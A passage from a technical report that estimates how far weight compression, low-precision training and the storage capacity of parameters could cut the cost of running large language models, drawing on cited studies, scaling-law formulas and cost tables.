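Putzky and colleagues unpack one layer block at a time into a buffer, and their model runs 1.5 to 2 times slower than the uncompressed one. Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) found in *LazyWeights* that software decoders on a small NVIDIA Jetson board were 15 to 20 times slower than the memory. Each token took 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as it did with the same weights in a fixed-width format.

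Decoding inside the matrix multiplication works better, because the restored weights never go back to main memory. Schätzle and Püschel (2026) did this on consumer graphics cards in *MINE*. With a 2.1-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, they generated tokens 2.52 times as fast as the best alternative on an RTX 4060 Ti and 1.48 times as fast on the quicker RTX 5090. But the fused code handles only one request at a time. For many other compressed versions of the model, their tuning program selected it only for the output layer on the RTX 5090.

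Data centres serve large batches, which should reduce the decoding work per request, since the chip decodes each weight once for all the requests in a step. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, tested this on four A100 chips with Mixtral 8x22B, an older mixture-of-experts model with 16-bit weights. Lossless coding shrank the weights from 262 to 164 GB and left room for 95 requests at once instead of 20. Throughput rose only 1.6-fold, from 241 to 391 tokens a second. The memory was equally full in both runs, so by the formula for the reference case, throughput would have risen almost fivefold. Gains calculated from memory alone are therefore upper bounds.

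Prefill is a better fit because one decoding pass serves thousands of input tokens. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) recommends its decoder for prefill and image generation for this reason.

Tan and colleagues also report that lossless coding could shrink the formats operators use, which have group scales, by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Sanyal and colleagues get a similar reduction of 6 to 21 percent from coding alone. Tan and colleagues find reductions of up to tenfold for some plain 4-bit formats, in which each weight carries only 0.6 to 1 bit of information. Rounding must already have removed most of the weights' detail in those models, which makes them a poor baseline.

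A decoder built into the chip would remove the speed problem. Sanyal and colleagues designed one for the Jetson that takes up about 0.2 square millimetres, and they estimate that it would cut the time per token by 10 to 36 percent compared with the best existing format of similar quality. Each chip in the reference machine would have to decode about 5 trillion weights per second. Simply scaling up their design to that rate gives a decoder of 4 to 5 square millimetres, a small part of a large chip. Such a decoder would count as better hardware rather than as headroom on the chips of 2026.

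### Ways around the limit

The theoretical limit applies to Gaussian weights. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) found that real weights follow a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. Gaussian numbers are the hardest to compress for a given variance, so a method that found structure in the weights could do better than this limit. There is no sign of a large gain, since Ordentlich and Polyanskiy describe trained weights as still very similar to independent Gaussian ones. Many current methods rotate the weights to make them more Gaussian, because that reduces outliers.

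The second assumption is weaker. The formula measures the squared error in each layer's output, but users care about the output of the whole model. Errors in different layers can cancel, and some have no effect on the answer. This matters a lot at low rates. For Llama-3.2-1B at 1 bit, fine-tuning a few scale factors to match the original model's final output cut the perplexity from 82 to 30 without changing the integers.

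Most importantly, the 2^(−2R) law limits how faithfully one particular set of weights can be copied in a given number of bits, so it doesn't set a minimum cost for running a model of the same capability. Another set of weights may have that capability and take up less space. Training can search for such a set by keeping the weights in few bits throughout or by using fewer weights. Storing a model's knowledge also takes some minimum number of bits, but that may be far fewer than a faithful copy of the weights needs.

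### Damage that perplexity misses

Perplexity may rise very little when compression makes a model lose rare facts, because it averages over all tokens and most tokens in ordinary text are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a rare fact, and compression cuts the probability of the right token from 90 percent to 0.9 percent. The model has practically lost the fact, but its perplexity rises by a factor of only 100^(1/1000), or less than half a percent. This is smaller than the increase from compressing Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits.

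Fine-tuning can also hide damage from rounding. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B at 4.125 bits has a perplexity of 9.67, slightly better than the original model's 9.73. Rounding can't have added information, so the tuning must have improved the model's fit to this kind of text. The 3.125-bit version's score of 9.73, equal to the original's, therefore doesn't prove that nothing was lost.

Task scores also show the gap between perplexity and ability. Putzky and colleagues report average accuracy on eight standard tests, where a completely collapsed model still scores about 30 percent. At 2.1 bits, the perplexity of the first Llama 7B rose by 40 percent and its accuracy fell from 63.5 to 37.5 percent. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose more, by 52 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 64.9 to 57.5 percent. Both models date from 2023 and nobody would deploy them now, but perplexity is still an unreliable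 measure of how much ability a compressed model has lost.

Compression seems to hurt performance more on tasks with several steps than on those with a single answer. Sanyal and colleagues compared their compressed models with the best existing format that kept perplexity within the same allowance. Their models scored at most 1.5 points lower on three multiple-choice tests, but up to 3.2 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. Putzky and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which quantized models did worse at following instructions and low-bit versions of reasoning models lost ability.

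Their own results are more encouraging. They report negligible losses at 3 bits on tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following with models tuned for conversation, and still strong scores at 2 bits. But these tasks are short, and they leave broader tests on real-world work for later. An agent may take hundreds of steps. If it gets each step right 99.8 percent of the time, it completes 200 steps without an error in 67 percent of attempts, compared with 37 percent if it gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time. A difference of 0.3 points is too small to show up in most benchmark results, so claims that 2 or 3 bits are "lossless" remain unproven for long agent tasks, which use the most tokens.

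### The gain in the reference case

Even if compression did no damage, it would reduce the cost by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of bits. At 100,000 tokens of context, the caches fill two thirds of the reference machine's memory. Smaller weights leave room for more requests, but the machine still takes 23.4 milliseconds to read its full memory.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Requests in the batch | Throughput | Cost per million output tokens |
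| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 500 GB | 142 | 1 | $1.09 |
| 3 | 375 GB | 160 | 1.13× | $0.97 |
| 2 | 250 GB | 178 | 1.25× | $0.88 |
| 1 | 125 GB | 196 | 1.38× | $0.80 |
| 0 | 0 GB | 214 | 1.5× | $0.73 |

Compressing the weights from 4 bits to 2 raises throughput by 25 percent. Weights that took up no space would raise it by 50 percent over 4 bits. The gain at 2 bits is the same for short chats of 2,000 tokens, because the arithmetic still takes no longer than reading memory. If the 2-bit model needed 25 percent more tokens to finish a task, the compression would save nothing.

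Operators who sell faster output gain more, because they run smaller batches and spend a larger share of each step reading weights. At 85 tokens a second per user, the reference machine serves 39 requests with 4-bit weights and about 55 with 2-bit weights, or 1.4 times as many. Someone who runs short chats alone on a single card gets nearly the full factor of two.

No published study reports how much further compression could cut the cost of running a large 2026 model that already uses 4-bit weights. Losslessly compressing those weights would raise throughput at long context by 4 to 12 percent if decoding took no time. Using 3-bit weights would raise it by 13 percent, probably with a small loss of capability, and using 2-bit weights would raise it by 25 percent, with a loss that nobody has measured on long tasks. A reasonable estimate is therefore that post-training compression alone could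 cut cost by a factor of 1.05 to 1.25, most likely about 1.1, and by up to 1.4 for fast output if 2-bit weights turn out to be good enough.

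## Training a model to run at low precision

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training rather than afterwards, so the model can learn weights that work well in few bits. It requires a training run, or at least the last part of one, but at 2 bits and below it produces far better models than rounding after training.

### Learning with rounded weights

During quantization-aware training, the computer keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. The forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, uses a rounded version of that copy. The computer uses the error in those predictions to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move, and applies the update to the full-precision copy. The next step uses a newly rounded version.

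The higher-precision copy lets small updates add up. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and the copy stores a weight as 0.12, which the forward pass rounds to 0.1. Without the copy, rounding would erase every update of 0.01, because each is too small to move the weight to the next permitted value. With the copy, four such updates bring the weight to 0.16, and the forward pass switches to 0.2. After training, the developer discards the copy and ships only the rounded weights.

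Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so a correctly computed gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, computes the gradient as if the rounded weight changed by the same amount as the full-precision copy. This estimate is worst for weights with a large rounding error, so *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) blocks the gradient wherever the error exceeds half the distance between two permitted values. It also rotates the weights before rounding, as do many methods for models that have already been trained.

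The backward pass still runs at high precision, so training this way costs slightly more than ordinary training. But the low-bit phase can be short. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divided 100 billion training tokens between ordinary training and a later low-bit phase for a model with 125 million parameters. Accuracy peaked when the low-bit phase got about 10 percent of the tokens. Moonshot AI likewise added 4-bit rounding to Kimi K2 Thinking only after pretraining.

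### What a bit is worth in parameters

Researchers predict a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that lowering the precision P has the same effect as removing parameters. In the form that Panferov and colleagues use, the law is:

L = A × (N × eff(P))^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

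A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to many small training runs, and E is the loss that scaling cannot remove. The factor eff(P) is the fraction of the parameters that remains effective at P bits, with eff(16) set to 1.

If the weights must fit into a fixed memory of M bits, then N = M / P, and the first term becomes A × (M × eff(P) / P)^(−α). With M and the training data fixed, only eff(P) / P can still change, and the loss is lowest where that ratio is highest. The values that Panferov and colleagues fitted for models with both weights and activations at P bits give the following results for a budget of 8 GB. (Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from its input.)

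| Bits P | eff(P) | Parameters that fit in 8 GB | Effective parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.00 | 4 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 8 | 1.02 | 8 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 4 | 0.70 | 16 billion | 11.2 billion |
| 3 | 0.43 | 21.3 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 2 | 0.16 | 32 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 1 | 0.02 | 64 billion | 1.3 billion |

The best choice here is 4 bits, which gives nearly three times as many effective parameters as a 16-bit model that uses the same memory. Below 4 bits, the extra parameters that fit in memory don't make up for each one being less effective.

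The rule is approximate because it leaves out the parts of a model that stay at 16 bits and the computing needed for training. A model with 16 billion parameters needs four times as much computing to train as one with 4 billion on the same data.

### Why the studies disagree about the best number of bits

In 2022, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer argued for 4-bit precision after rounding finished models of many sizes. Two years later, Kumar and colleagues trained 465 models, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, and estimated the optimum at 7 to 8 bits. Their optimum minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training compute, with weights, activations and attention all at the same precision, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier result. An operator who wants cheap inference has a different goal, and training methods have improved since.

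In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) used a quantizer based on k-means, which sorts the weights of a matrix into clusters and takes the cluster centres as the permitted values. Unlike the values in a uniform grid, these centres needn't be evenly spaced.

| | Panferov and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Maskey and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 30 to 800 million | 125 million to 8 billion | 4, 12 and 31 billion (0.8 to 3.9 billion for the scaling law) |
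| Training | from scratch, 100 tokens per parameter | finished models, with 10 billion more tokens at 3 and 4 bits and 30 billion below that | from scratch, 150 billion tokens (8 to 50 billion for the scaling law) |
| Rounded parts | weights and activations | weights | weights |
| Quantizer | uniform grid after a rotation | a different grid for each precision, with learned scales | k-means or uniform, one scale per 64 weights |
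| Held fixed | model size in memory, tokens per parameter | model size in memory | weight memory (about 8 GB), training tokens |
| Best precision | 4 bits | 1.58, 2 and 3 bits about level, often ahead of 4 | 1 bit with k-means, 2 bits with a uniform grid |

Most of the disagreement comes from the activations. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, in models of up to 200 million parameters, 2 bits worked best and 1 bit was about as good as 3. So all three studies favour fewer than 4 bits for weights alone, but they disagree on how far below 4 to go.

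The choice of quantizer matters more at lower precision. Liu and colleagues found that grids that work at 4 bits fail at 2, so a study that uses one kind of grid throughout will make low precision look worse than it is. Their 2-bit model with a billion parameters scored 1.8 points higher on reasoning tests than a 4-bit model with 600 million, and used less memory. Their 1-bit models were clearly worse. Maskey and colleagues found that 1-bit training runs often broke down early with a uniform grid but stayed stable with k-means. Their "1-bit" model uses 1.25 bits per weight, because it also stores a scale for every 64 weights.

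Better quantizers than these exist. *LiftQuant* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several 2-bit methods on Gaussian numbers. A plain integer grid leaves a mean squared error of 0.119 times the variance, and a code that encodes many weights together leaves 0.073, while the rate-distortion limit is 0.0625. A training method built on such codes could change the ranking again.

The "2-bit" uniform grid of Maskey and colleagues is ternary, meaning it has only three values (−1, 0 and 1). A ternary weight carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Ma and colleagues claimed in 2024 that ternary models could match 16-bit ones, but according to Liu and colleagues, the 16-bit models in that comparison were weak by later standards. Ternary values are also hard to pack efficiently into computer memory, and some software stores each one in 2 bits, which saves no memory over 2-bit weights.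 Liu and colleagues therefore prefer plain 2-bit weights, although the two are about equally accurate for their size.

The case for 1 bit is weaker than the title *1-Bit Wonder* suggests. Maskey and colleagues assume that eff(P) = 1 − e^(−P/γ), a curve that rises from zero and flattens. For any such curve, eff(P) / P falls as P rises, so the formula gives the fewest bits as the best choice whatever value of γ fits the data. Panferov and colleagues estimated eff(P) separately for each precision, which allowed their fit to show a peak in eff(P) / P at 4 bits.

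The direct comparison is better evidence. With the same amount of memory for weights, the 1-bit model with 31 billion parameters beat the 4-bit model with 12 billion on nine of twelve benchmarks. It led by 6.7 points on one version of a programming test but by less than a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it trailed by 3.3 points on school mathematics. On the tests that Maskey and colleagues ran during pretraining, the 4-bit model was level or ahead. The 4-bit model was trained on 13 tokens per parameter and the 1-bit model on only 5. Both numbers are far below the roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter of Meta's Llama 3 8B, so the comparison can't show how 1-bit weights would fare in a model trained that long.

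### Long training and later rounding

Models trained on more data per parameter lose more when someone rounds them afterwards. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* measured this on checkpoints saved during the training of the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that rounding with GPTQ raises the loss in proportion to

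D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the damage by 3.4, and lowering the precision from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by 4.9.

The trend holds on newer models. When Putzky and colleagues compressed Meta's models to 2.1 bits, the loss rose 3.4 times as much for Llama 3.1 70B as for Llama 2 70B. Meta trained the older model on about 2 trillion tokens and the newer one on about 15 trillion, a difference for which the formula predicts a factor of 2.9. But the formula's absolute values are out of date. It predicts that compressing a model of this size to 2 bits raises the loss by 0.5 after only 41 billion training tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had that increase after 15 trillion tokens, with a better compression method than GPTQ.

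Early in training, the weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, and the model has to work despite these changes. According to *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, the weights of a fully trained model often change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding pushes them far outside that range. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model stores more information in its weights the longer it trains, so that an error of the same size destroys more of it. They found that in small models, extra training data eventually made the rounded model worse, because the added damage from rounding outweighed what the model learned from that data.

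Training at low precision removes part of this problem, because a model that trains and runs at the same precision isn't damaged by later rounding. Kumar and colleagues also found that models trained at lower precision lose less when they are rounded further. But fewer bits still leave less room for information, which the scaling law represents as a lower eff(P). The law assumes that eff(P) stays the same however long training lasts. Kumar and colleagues tested this up to almost 1,000 tokens per parameter, but only on very small models and with at least 3 bits per weight.

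The best evidence on heavily trained models at 2 bits comes from Llama 3 8B, which averaged 74.6 percent on five reasoning tests at full precision. Rounding it to 2 bits with GPTQ reduced the score to 35.9 percent, about what guessing would give. Liu and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 71.2 percent, by training the 2-bit weights on another 30 billion tokens, but perplexity was still 30 percent higher than at full precision (8.0 instead of 6.15). More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, because their models at 2 bits and below stopped improving at around 30 billion tokens, whereas the 3-bit and 4-bit ones came close to full precision after 10 billion.

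### What models ship with and what chips can multiply

Developers have so far stopped at 4 bits. Maskey and colleagues write that the leading models long stayed at 16 bits and recently moved to 4-bit integers, and they give Kimi K2 Thinking as the example. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, likewise store only their expert weights in a 4-bit format. None of the low-bit training studies above includes a model of this size, or a mixture-of-experts model of any size.

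A format that saves memory doesn't necessarily save arithmetic. A GPU's multiplication circuits need both inputs in the same format, so if the weights have 4 bits and the activations 16, the chip must first expand the weights to 16 bits. Such a model takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one but needs just as much arithmetic. To save arithmetic, the developer has to round the activations too, and the chip must have circuits for the lower-precision format.

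According to Panferov and colleagues, hardware support for multiplication goes no lower than 4 bits. NVIDIA's Ampere generation can multiply 4-bit integers, and Blackwell, the generation in the reference machine, supports 4-bit floating-point numbers. In Panferov and colleagues' training runs, the floating-point format did slightly worse than the integer one. Liu and colleagues call for NVIDIA to add support for 2-bit integers. Until a manufacturer does, weights of 1, 2 or 3 bits can save only memory.

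Even the memory saving depends on good software. On an L40S, a smaller data-centre card, Maskey and colleagues' decoder used 83 percent of the memory bandwidth for 4-bit weights but only 51 percent for 1-bit weights. Their 1-bit model therefore generated 61 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 79 for the 4-bit model of the same size in memory. At a batch size of 256, low-bit weights brought no speed-up because arithmetic had become the limit on speed.

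That last result applies less to sparse models at long context. In the reference case, each of the 142 requests uses 8 of 384 experts, so the average expert handles about three tokens per step. Reading its weights then takes much longer than multiplying by them. In the batch of 7,140 short chats, the average expert handles about 149 tokens, which is enough for 16-bit arithmetic to limit the speed.

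### What going below 4 bits would still save

At fixed capability, a model with fewer bits per weight needs more weights. The fitted curve of Maskey and colleagues, with γ = 3.32 for k-means, shows how many. It gives eff = 0.72 at 4.25 bits, 0.49 at 2.25 and 0.31 at 1.25, where the extra quarter of a bit is for the scales. To keep the number of effective parameters constant, a 2-bit model needs 1.47 times as many weights as a 4-bit one, and a 1-bit model 2.3 times as many. Applied to the reference case at 100,000 tokens of context, with the cache unchanged, these ratios give:

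| Weights | Parameters | Weight memory | Requests in the batch | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bits | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 142 | $1.09 |
| 2 bits | 1.47 trillion | 388 GB | 158 | $0.98 |
| 1 bit | 2.3 trillion | 338 GB | 166 | $0.94 |

The 1-bit model saves only 32 percent of the weight memory and raises throughput by 16 percent. The curve comes from briefly trained dense models with at most 3.9 billion parameters, so for a heavily trained model these gains are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates.

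They also depend on where the extra parameters go. The 31-billion-parameter model of Maskey and colleagues has 60 layers and the 12-billion one has 48, so the larger model's cache per token is 25 percent larger. If the reference case's cache grew by as much, the 1-bit version would serve 132 long requests, fewer than the 4-bit version does now. For short chats, the deciding factor is the number of active parameters. If it rose 2.3-fold, arithmetic would take 34 milliseconds per step, longer than the 23.4 needed to read the memory, and throughput would fall by a fifth. To avoid these losses, a developer would have to put the extra parameters into additional experts and keep the active number constant. That might work, but the scaling laws for low precision were not fitted to such models.

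Rounding the activations to 4 bits should let existing chips do arithmetic up to twice as fast as at the 8 bits assumed in the reference case. This gains nothing during decode, where reading memory is the limit in both worked examples. In prefill, where arithmetic is the limit, it could nearly halve the time spent on the weights. Going by the eff values of Panferov and colleagues at 8 and 4 bits, the model might need up to 1.46 times as many parameters to make up for the coarser activations, so the gain at fixed capability is between 1.4-fold and twofold. In their test on a consumer card, prefill with a small 4-bit model ran only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as with a 16-bit one, although the ratio of the bits would allow a factor of four. Larger models should get closer to the theoretical speedup, because matrix multiplications take up more of their time.

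No study gives the remaining saving here either, but a reasonable estimate is that training below 4 bits would cut the cost of output at long context by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2, most likely about 1.1, and the cost of fast output by a factor of up to 1.25. This factor replaces the one for compressing a finished model rather than multiplying it, because both methods shrink the same 500 GB. An operator that still uses 8-bit arithmetic could also cut the cost of the weight arithmetic in prefill by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, after accounting for overheads and the extra parameters.

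## Estimating how many parameters knowledge needs

Some abilities depend on facts that a model can't infer, such as the year a museum opened. Storing such a fact takes a minimum number of bits, however well the developer trains the model. If each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, a model that stores a given set of facts can't shrink below a certain size. Several groups have measured this capacity, and their results range from 0.8 to almost 4 bits per parameter.

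### Counting bits in made-up biographies

Measuring how many bits a model stores requires knowing exactly how much information its training text contains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore generated short English biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16 bits. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name.

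A trained model is rarely certain of an answer, so the formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains:

capacity = (bits in the facts − bits of uncertainty after training) / number of parameters

If a model gives the right university a probability of 1/4, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored 6.2 of the 8.2 bits. The ordinary words around the facts don't count.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of the GPT-2 type, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on up to 10 million biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the peak was at least 2 bits per parameter at every size, and no model exceeded 2.3. The models could also use most of what they had stored. After practice on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half. Other conditions gave lower figures:

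| Condition | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures to each fact, 16-bit weights | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 8 bits afterwards | 2 |
| The same, rounded to 4 bits afterwards | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the text useless | about 0.05 |

The mixture-of-experts model used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token but stored almost as much knowledge as a dense model of the same total size. Its facts must therefore be spread over all the experts, including those that most tokens don't use.

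The 4-bit figure comes from GPTQ, which rounds weights after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training, as was done for Kimi K2 Thinking. The studies of low-precision training in the previous section measured loss and benchmark scores, not stored facts, so the capacity of a weight trained at 4 bits is unknown.

The useless text in the last row was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw twice. The model learned almost nothing about these people, but their biographies slowed its learning of the useful facts. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might precede an article, shrank the loss from 20-fold to twofold. So the amount of knowledge a real model holds depends heavily on how its developer prepared the data.

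### Random strings and random labels

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string carries 704. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a string better than chance only if it has memorized part of it. The number of bits memorized is 704 minus the length in bits of the shortest encoding of the string using the model's predictions. As the number of strings grew, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

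Two studies used variants of this method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) made two-layer models memorize a random label for each pair of numbers.

| Study | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about a named person | 2 |
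| Morris and colleagues | every token of a random string | 3.6 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, whole model | every token of a random string | 3.95 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, adapters | the same, per trained parameter | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | one random label per input | 0.8 |

The length of training explains part of the spread. In the whole-model test by Tan, Du and Feng, the measured figure rose from 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings each. Over that many steps, a model with 7 million parameters is trained about 57,000 times on each string in a set just large enough to fill it, compared with 1,000 exposures for a fact in the biographies.

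The tasks also differ. To reproduce a random string, the model only has to continue it from its beginning. To recall a birth date, it has to respond to a question worded in a new way, and it must also use parameters for English, which the count leaves out. Song and Ye count only the label, about 7 bits, so their figure excludes whatever the model needs to tell thousands of similar inputs apart.

Measured storage per parameter can also be low because of an unrelated bottleneck. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter because the frozen output layer could not express confident predictions. With one extra trainable number to scale the output, the same adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, so the lower figure does not show that adapters need a pretrained model beneath them.

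Two bits per parameter is the more relevant figure for estimating the size of a real model, because users want facts in answer to questions. Even that figure is optimistic for facts that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the training text.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer, the standard design of language models, can memorize N labels with only about √N parameters if the inputs are distinct enough. By that formula, a million parameters could hold a trillion yes-or-no labels. But those labels contain a trillion bits, so each parameter would have to be about a million bits long. Cost depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the bits in each, and this proof can't reduce that product below the information in the labels.

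### What larger models recall

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested how size affects factual knowledge in models that people use. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution, or for the research field and one piece of work of a little-known computer scientist. Li fitted a line relating the percentage of correct answers to the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explains 91 percent of the variance in scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. By the same fit, halving the number of parameters lowers the score by about 5 points.

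Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with the results from the biographies. Knowledge takes up memory but needs little arithmetic per token.

Li also tested whether newer models recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on the science exam GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Li concludes that facts don't compress the way skills do. The data don't rule out some improvement in recall, though, because the confidence interval extends up to 0.33 points a month. At that rate, the size needed for a given score would fall 1.8-fold a year.

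There are other reasons for caution:

- Li sorted the questions into tiers by which of six models, from small to large, could answer them, and dropped about 15 percent because a smaller model was right where a larger one was wrong. This selection strengthens the link between size and recall.
- A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 15 percent, so the newer model appears to know far less.
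- The 90 percent prediction band extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes out at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Only two model sizes anchor the line at a trillion parameters or more.

The first version was even less reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the scoring differed from its description and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li has since dropped the penalty and removed 89 flawed questions.

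### The storage floor

If each parameter can hold 2 bits of knowledge, the reference case's trillion parameters can hold 250 GB. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 500 GB, so if the model is full and must keep everything, its weights can shrink at most twofold. If each parameter can hold 3.6 bits, the capacity is 450 GB, and the weights of a full model can hardly shrink at all.

The result depends on the capacity that one assumes:

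| Bits per parameter | Knowledge held | Largest possible reduction in weights | Throughput at 100,000 tokens of context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 (random strings) | 450 GB | 1.1× | 1.05× |
| 2 (biographies) | 250 GB | 2× | 1.25× |
| 1.54 (biographies, mixture of experts) | 192 GB | 2.6× | 1.31× |
| 0.7 (biographies, rounded to 4 bits) | 88 GB | 5.7× | 1.41× |

Formats that store facts less efficiently seem to have more room for improvement. But the last row describes waste in one rounding method, and a better method may already have removed that waste in the reference case. The first row is doubtful because it may overstate how much a weight can store. Morris and colleagues used 16-bit and 32-bit weights, and nobody has shown that a 4-bit weight can hold 3.6 bits.

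These reductions are upper limits, and known methods don't come close to them. Reaching a limit would require every stored bit to hold one bit of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li's 8-bit models held a quarter of a bit of knowledge per stored bit. The largest model in their capacity measurements had half a billion parameters, so applying this figure to the reference case also means extrapolating to a model 2,000 times larger.

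The argument shows that costs can't fall much further only if real models store as much as their parameters can hold and users need what the models store.

### Whether real models are full

Developers train models on far more text than the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The tokens take up about 7 TB, but at 3.6 bits per parameter the model can memorize only 3.6 GB. In their experiments on web text, small models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they stored less about each passage and more about patterns common to many. A model at capacity can therefore be storing such patterns as well as facts, and no one has measured how a large model divides its capacity between the two.

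Recall varies widely between models of the same size, which suggests that many could store more facts than they do. On Li's line, NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B scores as well as a typical model with 490 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B scores as well as one more than three times its size. Some of the difference may instead come from a greater willingness to guess, which Li's scoring doesn't penalize.

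A model may also hold a fact that it can't produce on demand. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts the errors of 13 models into missing facts and failed recall. It reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts but fail to recall 26 to 34 percent of them directly. When the models reason before answering, the failures drop to 11 or 12 percent. In an extreme case from Li's data, reasoning raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 17.3 points with the same weights, as much as a twelvefold increase in size would on the fitted line. The average gain over 30 pairs was only 2.3 points.

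Larger models may also recall more because they learn faster, not because smaller ones have run out of space. Song and Ye found that the number of passes over the data that a model needs to memorize a set of labels grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the set takes up:

passes ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × share of capacity)

A model needs about 3,100 passes over a data set to learn it when the set fills half of the model's capacity. A model twice as large, in which the same set fills a quarter of the capacity, needs about 190. These were tiny models on an artificial task, but if the same effect holds in language models, a larger model could learn facts that appear only rarely in its training text. A developer could get the same facts into a smaller model by repeating them more often. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewriting a biography many times takes up no extra capacity and can even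 help.

Developers can also make better choices about what a model stores. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes research in which removing part of the training data helped a model make better use of its limited capacity.

### Whether the task needs the facts

A model that repairs software doesn't need to store unrelated facts, such as when a museum opened. If the fixed capability is a score on coding tasks, the minimum number of parameters depends on how much information those tasks require, which nobody has measured.

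Estimates for general knowledge differ widely. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion parameters could hold. That would be less than 1 percent of the capacity of the reference case. But they assumed less than 0.7 bit of knowledge per word and didn't measure it. Li cites a much higher 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, in 100 training passes. Most users will never ask about most of its entries. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expects that developers won't find it worthwhile to train on the rarest facts.

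Dropping facts hurts a model when a task needs one of them. Li found that models gave a wrong year in 37 to 47 percent of their answers about founding years, because any plausible four-digit number will do as a guess. When GPT-4.1 didn't get one of the most obscure questions right, it gave a wrong answer 98 percent of the time instead of declining. GPT-5's small versions did so only 3 to 4 percent of the time. Developers can therefore train a small model to notice when it lacks a fact, and it can then look the fact up.

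### Keeping facts outside the weights

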